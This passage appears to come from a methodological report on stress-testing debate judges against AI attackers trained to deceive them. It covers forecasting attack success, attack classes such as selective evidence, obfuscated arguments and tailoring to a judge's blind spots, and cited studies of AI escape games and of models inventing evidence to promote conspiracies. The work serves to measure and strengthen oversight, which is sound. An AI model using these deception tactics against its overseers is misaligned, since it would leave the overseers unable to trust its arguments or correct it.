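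The Go adversaries learned by playing an enormous number of games against an unchanging opponent. Nobody can copy a human judge or consult one that many times, and people may become suspicious when an opponent behaves strangely. The ring attack also relies on a mistake that people avoid. Every game of Go has a clear winner, while an attacker of human judges needs questions with known answers. The Go results therefore don't show that people have weaknesses this severe or this easy to find.

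The analogy is much closer when the judge is a model, especially one trained to imitate people so that debate training can query it millions of times. That judge is a fixed network, and a debater could practice against it in much the same way.

Two further results make the risk to people harder to dismiss. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs that it had never trained against. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, also learned the trick by studying game records. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. So an attacker could discover a trick on a surrogate, and a person who understood it could use it against other judges much more successfully than the program that found it. It is not known whether people share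 any such weakness with their surrogates.

### Back-testing a forecast

Back-testing means making a forecast from old or limited data and checking it against results that the forecaster left out. For judges, the experimenter first ranks attackers by strength, using a measure other than their success against the judge, such as general test scores, the number of sampled arguments, or the length of training. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N calculations would provide a convenient series. The experimenter then sets aside the strongest attacker, fits a trend to the others' results, and writes down a prediction for the strongest with a margin of error. The experimenter tests the strongest attacker against the judge only after recording this prediction, and uses new questions.

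The test also needs enough verdicts to expose a wrong forecast. If the judge is forecast to err on 19% of questions and the strongest attacker argues on 100, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the forecast could easily pass even if the true rate is 25%. A correct forecast for a slightly stronger attacker is also weak evidence about an attacker whose advantage is ten times as large.

### Forecasting from differences in ability

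In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) fitted trends that could serve as forecasts of this kind. They studied four games in which an attacker tries to defeat an overseer: debate, a game where a hidden killer deceives fellow players, one where a programmer hides malicious code from a reviewer, and one where an AI tries to escape from a fictional company.

In each game, each model received one Elo rating as an attacker and another as an overseer, so the gap between an attacker's rating and an overseer's gives the overseer's expected chance of winning.

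The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assumed that skill in a game stays flat below some minimum ability, rises in a straight line, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. If g is general ability, g₁ and g₂ are the two turning points, and α is the slope, skill between the turning points is

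E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where E₁ is the level of the lower plateau. Suppose attackers gain half a rating point for each point of general ability. An attacker 200 points more able then gains 100 rating points, and an overseer who used to win 80% of the time would win about 69%.

A simple counting game confirmed the three-part pattern, but in real data the turning points may lie outside the range of models tested. The researchers used a statistical criterion that favors simpler curves unless a more complicated one fits considerably better. This is a sensible way to describe the data, but it can't reveal a bend that no tested model has reached. If every available attacker is still on the lower plateau, the forecast will be flat even when slightly stronger attackers would start to succeed.

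On three of the four debate question sets, the judge's rating rose with its general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. On the fourth, both ratings were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good overseer might cope with extremely persuasive debaters. But both debaters counted as the attacker, so a more able model also improved the honest side's arguments. The flat debater ratings are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if only the dishonest debater became stronger.

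Engels and colleagues also estimated how well oversight would work across a 400-point gap in general ability. They assumed a chain in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. The estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other games. Debate's lead comes mostly from its format, because a judge who picks between two answers at random is right half the time.

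The 400-point gap is also wider than the range of Chatbot Arena ratings in the study, which ran from 1103 to 1377. Any estimate for that gap extends the lines to a system more able than the best model tested. Engels and colleagues report no test in which they left out the strongest models and predicted those models' results, so these extrapolations still need a back-test.

The game about malicious code shows another way to misread a trend. More able attackers won more often only because they were more likely to write malicious code that worked. When the code did work, they were no better at hiding it from the reviewer. Similarly, if attackers in a debate experiment improved mainly by misquoting the source less often, their progress would level off once they stopped misquoting it. An experimenter should fit separate trends to whether an attack is usable and whether it fools the judge.

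### Forecasting rare successes from a small sample

An attacker can also become more dangerous by trying more arguments of the same quality. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to forecast this risk. The paper covers prompts that make a language model misbehave, but the mathematics also applies to arguments that make a judge err.

For each prompt x, they estimate p(x), the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt that fails once may still have a small chance of succeeding, so p(x) carries more information than a single response. They convert it into a score,

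ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory (the statistics of very large or rare values) says that the highest scores follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, once ψ is large enough. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare. Setting that share equal to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed:

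ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

They estimate a and b from only the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line to much larger n.

Suppose an experimenter applies this to a judge and finds that one argument in 100 has at least a 1% chance of fooling the judge, and one in 1,000 has at least a 5% chance. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 4.61 to 3.00, or by about 35%. The straight line implies the same proportional fall for every further tenfold increase in n, to 1.95 and then 1.27. The method therefore predicts that one argument in 10,000 has at least a 14% chance of fooling the judge, and one in 100,000 at least a 28% chance.

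Jones and colleagues back-tested their forecasts by generating up to 100,000 prompts, fitting the line to samples of 100 to 1,000, and comparing its predictions with the highest probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful response, which was often tiny. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

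A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the method did considerably better than fitting a curve to all the scores. Across all sample sizes, it underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the curve. Underestimates matter most for safety because they make a system look more reliable than it is. In a smaller experiment that counted any useful harmful response, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

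*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses such estimates to forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts is dangerous. The calculation is similar to the one in the earlier example, where an attacker searches 500 questions for one that the judge gets wrong.

These methods suit a best-of-N attacker because raising N means drawing more arguments from the same source. But they assume the source doesn't change. Jones and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's responses, and their largest forecasts cover only about a thousandfold increase. The fit is also sensitive to which ten prompts happen to score highest. A forecast from one model's arguments is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive a better arguer would be, or the same model after training against the judge.

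Testing with human judges is slow here too, because estimating the probability that an argument fools people requires many verdicts on it. Showing 1,000 arguments to 100 people each would take more than 8,000 hours at five minutes per verdict. The experimenter could save most of that time by dropping arguments that fool none of their first few judges, since only the ten highest scores affect the line.

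### How a new attack class breaks the trend

Suppose four attackers, evenly spaced in general ability, argue for wrong answers using ordinary rhetoric. From the weakest attacker to the strongest, the judge accepts 5%, 7%, 10% and 14% of these answers. An experimenter fits a straight line to the log odds of acceptance for the first three attackers and predicts 14% for the fourth, which matches the result. Fitting a line to all four in the same way, the experimenter predicts 19% for a fifth.

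But the fifth attacker is also the first that can construct obfuscated arguments. It can do so on half of the questions, and the judge accepts 70% of those arguments. On the other half, it uses ordinary rhetoric and succeeds 19% of the time, as forecast. The judge's overall error rate under attack is the average of 70% and 19%, or about 45%, which is more than twice the forecast.

More data from the four weaker attackers would have made the 19% forecast more precise without bringing it closer to 45%. The successful back-test didn't reveal the error because the fourth attacker used the same methods as the first three. A forecast based on human persuaders, from ordinary people to elite debaters, could have similarly underestimated how persuasive current AI would be, since much of AI's lead over them seems to come from making far more claims per conversation.

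Experimenters can reduce this problem by recording the attack class of each winning argument and fitting a separate trend for each class. A class that appears only among the strongest attackers deserves attention even if it contributes few wins, because the overall trend will barely reflect it. For example, if obfuscated arguments made up 0%, 0%, 0% and 1% of the attempts by four increasingly strong attackers, the overall trend would still look smooth.

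Experimenters can also leave out a whole class of attacks to test how far an unforeseen class could throw off the forecast. For example, they could forecast the strongest attacker's success rate from attackers forbidden to use long arguments, then lift the restriction for the strongest one. If it succeeds 25 percentage points more often than forecast, that gap is the error from failing to foresee long arguments with this judge. Repeating the test with other classes gives a range of plausible errors. That range covers only attacks that someone already knows how to carry out, and a class that depends on concepts no person has could produce a larger error.

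## Combining proxies in one experiment and reporting the result

A judge who resists one kind of attacker may have no defense against another, so a serious test needs several attackers. The table compares the attacks each proxy can attempt. "Tested" means the proxy carries out the attack well enough for the judge's error rate to be informative. "Partly" means the proxy manages only a weaker version, or researchers have tried it only on model judges. "Missed" means a judge could do well against the proxy and still be defenseless against the attack. Verdicts marked with a dagger (†) rest on argument, and all others rest on at least one experiment.

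| Attack class | Skilled humans | Hidden information | Best-of-N | Trained persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Missed: people write too slowly | Missed†: short texts offer little material | Partly: models write at length, but most tests cap it | Partly: critics won by length until a rule capped it |
| False or selective evidence | Tested: human advisers often won with wrong answers | Tested: judges can't see what a debater leaves out | Partly: some models rarely agree to mislead | Partly: critics invented quotations, but for model judges |
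| Obfuscated arguments | Partly: debaters built them, but nobody measured how often they win | Missed†: questions about stories need only short arguments | Missed†: short turns leave no room for them | Missed†: simpler tricks win first |
| Tailoring to the judge | Partly†: people notice what confuses a judge | Missed†: the debater knows nothing about the judge | Partly†: a scorer can read the judge's earlier replies | Partly: persuaders learned to ask model listeners about their concerns |
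| The judge's blind spots | Missed†: too few debates to find rare errors | Missed†: questions come from ordinary datasets | Partly†: finds only what turns up in N samples | Partly: finds a model judge's errors, but not those only people make |
| Influence over many sessions | Missed†: each debate usually stands alone | Missed†: each debate usually stands alone | Missed†: the scorer rates one reply or conversation | Partly: an adviser that predicted people's trust chose when to lie |
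| Concepts nobody has yet | Missed†: people don't have them either | Partly†: the judge lacks facts but could understand them | Missed†: sampling adds no concepts | Missed†: practice at persuading adds no concepts |

Seventeen of the 28 verdicts, including the whole bottom row, are based only on argument. All the verdicts are for proxies as experimenters usually build them, so a different design could improve some of them. For example, lifting the word limit would let a model try to overwhelm the judge with a large volume of text.

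Best-of-N only partly covers false evidence, because models differ widely in how often they follow an instruction to mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. In the last of the four studies, the models had permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and raised belief by 23 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.2 tried in only 21%. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. An experimenter who used GPT-5.2 as the attacker without reading the transcripts might have concluded that people are very hard to mislead.

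Forbidding false statements weakens this attack but doesn't remove it. GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when allowed to invent evidence and by 4.6 points when told to use only accurate claims. Some of that drop came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory at all. When invention was allowed, the most accurate quarter of conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points, close to the average. Checking each claim or quotation will therefore miss many misleading arguments. Experimenters should record whether a winning argument used a false statement or a misleading choice of true ones.

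### Combinations that add coverage

Human attackers and models work well together because people are good at inventing tactics and models are good at trying them many times. Suppose a model writes a certain kind of evasion once in 10,000 arguments. Sixteen samples will almost never include it. If human attackers discover the evasion and a prompt describing it makes it appear once in 20 arguments, there is a 56% chance that at least one of sixteen samples will use it. The prompt also helps reinforcement learning, which can't reward a tactic that the persuader never tries.

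Giving a trained persuader information hidden from the judge also covers more of a superhuman persuader's advantages, because practice at persuading teaches a model little about the subject. Anthropic's 2023 experiments and those by Arnesen and colleagues already combined the two, but with short stories. A long technical file would give the persuader more to leave out. However, a single quotation from a hidden text may win the debate for the honest side, so some judges should be able to read the file.

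Other combinations produce a stronger attacker but still miss the attacks that both proxies miss on their own. If an experimenter trains a persuader against a surrogate judge and then uses the same surrogate to pick the persuader's best arguments, neither step will find errors that only people make. A second surrogate built from the same model would help little, but having people choose among the last few arguments would help more. Adding canvassers to a team of debaters still doesn't test attack by volume, because both groups type slowly.

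No combination of the four proxies covers concepts nobody has. Testing influence over many sessions mostly requires a different schedule, in which the same adviser meets the same judge repeatedly.

### Setting up the experiment

Suppose a company wants to know whether engineers could judge debates about why industrial equipment failed. It has 155 unpublished cases, each with a 200-page file and a cause that investigators later established. For each case, the company writes down the true cause and a tempting false one. Judges can search the file but have only 30 minutes per debate.

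The answer key needs to be very accurate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how mistakes in deciding which attacks succeeded can bias a measured success rate. An incorrect answer key has the same effect. If judges err at rate e and a share k of the answers in the key are wrong, the recorded error rate is roughly

e(1 − k) + (1 − e)k.

If the judge's true error rate were 12% and 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, the company would record an error rate of about 14%. A perfect judge would appear to err 3% of the time. The company should therefore drop any case on which two experts who have read the whole file disagree.

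Before the main experiment, engineers and experienced debaters spend a week trying to mislead a pilot group of judges. They supply the tactics, and the pilot verdicts help fine-tune a surrogate judge. UK AISI recommends small trials like this to improve experimental design in the field.

The main experiment has four arms, or groups of debates. In the no-attack baseline, an honest debater argues for the true cause, and nobody argues for the false one. Instead, the judge reads a short neutral note on why someone might believe the false cause. If the baseline also removed the honest debater, the experiment could not separate how much honest arguments help judges from how much dishonest ones harm them.

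The other three arms use attackers of increasing strength, all with access to the file. The first is a strong model prompted to argue for the false cause. The second is the same model with the human tactics in its prompts and best-of-16 selection. The third is also trained with reinforcement learning against the surrogate. The company confirms this ranking on the surrogate and checks a sample of transcripts to make sure each attacker argues for the false cause.

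The honest opponent should be as strong as the strongest attacker. Otherwise, judges may err only because nobody pointed out a flaw. The company builds the opponent from the same model as that attacker and gives it the same file, tactics and amount of training. It shouldn't aim for equal win rates, because an honest debater ought to win more often if debate works. The same opponent argues in every arm, so differences between arms come from the attacker. However, the weaker attackers then face a stronger opponent, which may exaggerate how steeply error rises with the attacker's strength.

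The number of turns in the test also has to match the protocol the company intends to use. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, training with a weakened judge and one extra rebuttal reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal. An extra turn in the test could therefore hide a serious weakness in the judge.

Finally, the company recruits judges who took no part in the pilot, because the pilot judges have already seen some of the tactics and the surrogate has learned from their verdicts. The honest side speaks first in half of the debates in each arm, so that speaking order doesn't affect the comparison.

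### How many debates

The number of debates depends on the smallest rise in error that the company wants to detect. For error rates p₁ in the baseline and p₂ under attack, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

debates. The 1.96 gives a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Detecting a rise from 12% to 20% takes about 325 debates per arm. A rise from 12% to 16% would take about 1,180.

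The formula assumes that every verdict is independent, but one careless judge may get several debates wrong. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs recommends the standard correction, which multiplies the sample size by a design effect of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of debates per judge and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same judge. With ten debates per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and each arm needs about 620 debates.

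That is nearly twice as many debates, but it requires only 62 judges per arm instead of 325, which may be much easier when judges must be engineers. With five debates per judge, each arm would need 455 debates and 91 judges. These numbers depend heavily on the correlation. If it were 0.2, ten debates per judge would require about 910 debates per arm. Because the correlation is hard to guess, the company should estimate it from the pilot.

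These figures assume that each judge stays in one arm. If judges saw debates from every arm, differences in how careful they are would mostly cancel out, and the experiment would need fewer debates. But a judge who catches the strongest attacker lying might become suspicious of everyone, which would affect the results in the other arms.

Treating repeated judgments from the same person as independent can make weak evidence look strong. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to each rate their trust in 40 AI answers. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and all came with explanations written to sound plausible. The main tests treated every rating as independent. If the correlation between ratings from the same person were 0.1, the design effect would be 4.9, and the 8,200 ratings would be worth only about 1,670 independent ones. This matters most for comparisons between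 groups of people, such as younger and older participants, and less for comparisons between right and wrong answers, because every participant rated both.

Cases cause a similar problem, since some mislead almost everyone. The company uses each of the 155 cases four times in every arm, so that no arm gets harder cases than another. Its analysis should still allow for differences between cases and between judges, much as Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for differences between issues, persuaders and listeners.

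Judges who drop out can also distort the result. In two of Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, people were less likely to drop out after talking to an AI than to a human. The researchers therefore removed enough people from the AI group to even out the dropout rates, choosing those whose removal would reduce the AI's lead the most. The AI still came out ahead. In the company's experiment, a judge who quits because an attack has confused them might well have reached the wrong verdict, so the company should report dropouts for each arm.

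### Deceiving and debriefing judges

Debate experiments need less deception than many psychology experiments, because judges already know that one of the two answers is wrong. The company can also warn them that some debaters are trying to mislead them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy beliefs, one group of participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them their belief was false. A similar warning would make the company's test more realistic, since judges in the real protocol would presumably know the risk.

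The company can't say which side is wrong until the judge has decided, so some judges will believe false claims in the meantime. It should get approval from an ethics committee and warn judges, before they agree to take part, that they may read inaccurate information. The consent form in Costello and colleagues' study included such a warning. The choice of questions also matters, because a false belief about an old pump failure is unlikely to hurt anyone, but one about a drug could.

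Costello and colleagues corrected false beliefs in two steps. Participants whom the AI had tried to convince of a theory first read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a second model, which had the full transcript and the first model's instructions and rebutted each false claim. In the first study, belief rose by 13.6 points during the misleading conversation, then fell by 19.2 points after the correction, ending about 6 points below where it started.

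That is encouraging, but participants gave these ratings immediately afterwards, so it isn't clear how long the correction's effect lasted. The misleading conversations had also increased belief in other conspiracy theories that participants hadn't discussed, and correcting individual claims may not undo that.

An attacker may have misled a debate judge with accurate quotations, and rebutting false claims does little to correct that. The company should tell each judge the true cause, show the evidence the attacker left out, and explain how the argument misled people. Judges who chose the right answer should get the same debriefing, because they may still have believed some false details.

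Debriefing judges after every debate would teach them the attacker's tactics and change their later verdicts. The company should therefore debrief each judge only after all ten debates, which take about five hours, and hold the debates on one day so that nobody goes home misinformed. A debriefed judge is no longer fresh and shouldn't take part in a later test of similar attackers.

### Reporting each attacker and attack class

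Suppose judges choose the false cause in 12% of baseline debates, and in 13%, 16% and 21% of debates against the three attackers. The average under attack is 16.7%, but it doesn't describe any real attacker. If the company added two more attackers as weak as the first, the average would fall to 15.2% even though the judges hadn't improved.

The report should also give separate results for each attack class. Suppose the strongest attacker relied on selective evidence in 520 debates and won 15% of them, and exploited ambiguous wording in the other 100 and won 52%. Its overall win rate would be 21%, but a better attacker might find a way to use ambiguity in almost every debate. The 52% could overstate how well ambiguity would work in the other debates, because the attacker may have used it only where it fitted well, but it is still a much better warning than the overall rate. The people who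 classify the arguments shouldn't know the verdicts, or they may look harder for tricks in the debates that the attacker won.

Fan and colleagues' results show that an average can hide large differences between people. When participants said they were relying mainly on the explanation, their average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Trust in wrong answers was also about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones. If its judges know some cases much better than others, the company should report those cases separately.

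Reporting only the attacker with the highest measured error can overstate that attacker's strength, as with the winner of a tournament among human attackers. If three attackers all had a true success rate of 20%, and each had 620 debates grouped by judge as above, the highest measured rate would average about 22%. Fan and colleagues compared more than 100 combinations of explanation styles, with an average of fewer than 60 ratings of wrong answers per combination, so the top places in their ranking are probably also partly due to luck.

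Retesting the winner with new judges and questions corrects for this luck. If the company instead wants to test whether any of the three attackers raises error above the baseline, it makes three comparisons, which increases the chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance level by three corrects for this, but raises the number of independent debates needed per arm from about 325 to 435, or from 620 to about 825 with ten debates per judge.

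An upper bound on the worst attacker's success rate needs no such correction. The company can calculate a 95% upper bound for each attacker and report the highest. That figure is at least as high as the bound for the truly worst attacker, so it covers that attacker's true rate at least 95% of the time.

Single-attempt and repeated-attempt results also belong in separate columns. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that comparing one attack's single-attempt rate with another's repeated-attempt rate gives little evidence of which attack is better. In debate, the single-attempt rate is more relevant if each question gets one debate, while the repeated-attempt rate matters if an attacker needs only one wrong verdict among hundreds.

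### When no judge is fooled

If a judge makes no errors in n independent debates, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a judge makes no errors in 300 debates, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 1%. This bound applies only to the attacker tested and to questions like those in the test. For n debates without an error, the bound is approximately 3/n, so showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes almost 3,000 error-free debates. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test with 300 debates would find no errors 74% of the time.

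Clustering weakens the bound. With ten debates per judge and a correlation of 0.1, 300 debates provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to almost 2%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate and recommends a statistical model in which the error rate varies between judges. The correlation has to come from a pilot or an earlier experiment, because it can't be estimated from a test with no errors.

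Deciding what counts as one trial can matter even more. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the result of the last, has run one trial. Similarly, if a persuader trained with reinforcement learning fails in 300 debates, the company has good evidence about that persuader but has tried the training method only once. Another run with a different starting point might have found a successful attack. To make a claim about the method, the company would have to train several persuaders independently.

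A failed attack is informative only if the same attack would have worked on a weak judge. Suppose a training method succeeds against 90% of judges with a serious weakness and 10% of acceptable ones. If one run fails, the odds that the judge has a serious weakness fall by a factor of nine. If the method succeeds against 85% of acceptable judges, perhaps because its definition of success is too lenient, a failure lowers the odds by only a third. The company should therefore include a positive control, such as a surrogate with a planted weakness, and report how often the attacker finds it. The attacker may still be worse at finding weaknesses in people than in surrogates.

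Few companies publish enough detail for readers to interpret a null result. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents about advanced models found only one measurement with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave the correlation between trials. For a judge test, readers need at least these three numbers, a description of how the attacker was built, the attacker's result on the positive control, and a list of the attack classes the test left out. Kaur also recommends setting the decision rule in advance, which prevents the company from choosing a lenient one after seeing the results.

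*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to specify the threat they are testing for, the exact model version and how they elicited its abilities. It recommends giving dangerous details to an independent third party and publishing that party's statement instead. This arrangement would also suit transcripts of successful attacks on judges. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts because they often contained personal data and because transcripts labeled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a persuader.

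### When to stop adding attackers

The company can stop early if the judges have clearly failed. If it can tolerate an error rate of 5% and the second attacker achieves 16%, it would learn more from improving the judges or the protocol than from building a stronger attacker.

If the judges are doing well, the company needs a rule, set beforehand, for when to stop adding attackers. It might stop after two new attackers in a row, built in different ways, add less than five percentage points to the highest error rate and reveal no new class of successful attack. Both should pass the positive control. Two more versions of the same trained model wouldn't count, because they would probably miss the same weaknesses.

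"No significant increase" isn't enough to meet this rule. Suppose a new attacker's error rate is one point higher than the previous attacker's, with a 95% confidence interval from five points lower to seven points higher. The difference isn't significant, but the error rate could plausibly have risen by seven points. For null results, Costello and colleagues report the largest difference within the confidence interval, and the company should do the same. With about 325 independent debates per attacker and error rates near 20%, the company can't rule out a five-point rise unless the new attacker's measured error rate happens to be slightly lower than the old one's. It would need more debates or a looser rule.

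Eventually, no available attacker will be able to fill the remaining gaps. More testing can then make the estimated error rates more precise, but it can't cover another class of attack.

### Stating the result

For the company's experiment, with 620 debates in each arm, the evidence would support this statement:

> Engineers had 30 minutes to judge each debate about the cause of an equipment failure. They chose the false cause in 12% of debates when nobody argued for it (95% confidence interval 8–16%). They chose it in 21% (17–25%) when a model trained against a surrogate judge argued for it and faced an equally trained honest opponent. The attacker won 15% of the debates in which it used selective evidence and 52% of those in which it used ambiguous wording. The test did not cover attack by volume, influence over several sessions or arguments based on concepts that people lack. The error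 rate could be higher with a stronger attacker or different questions.

This statement about the same experiment goes too far:

> Engineers can reliably judge debates against AI systems trained to deceive them. They found the true cause in 83% of these debates, so even a much more persuasive system would rarely mislead them.

The 83% is an average across all three attackers. Only one of them was trained in deception, and against that one the engineers were right 79% of the time. Error rose with each stronger attacker, and the experiment included none more persuasive than the one trained in deception.
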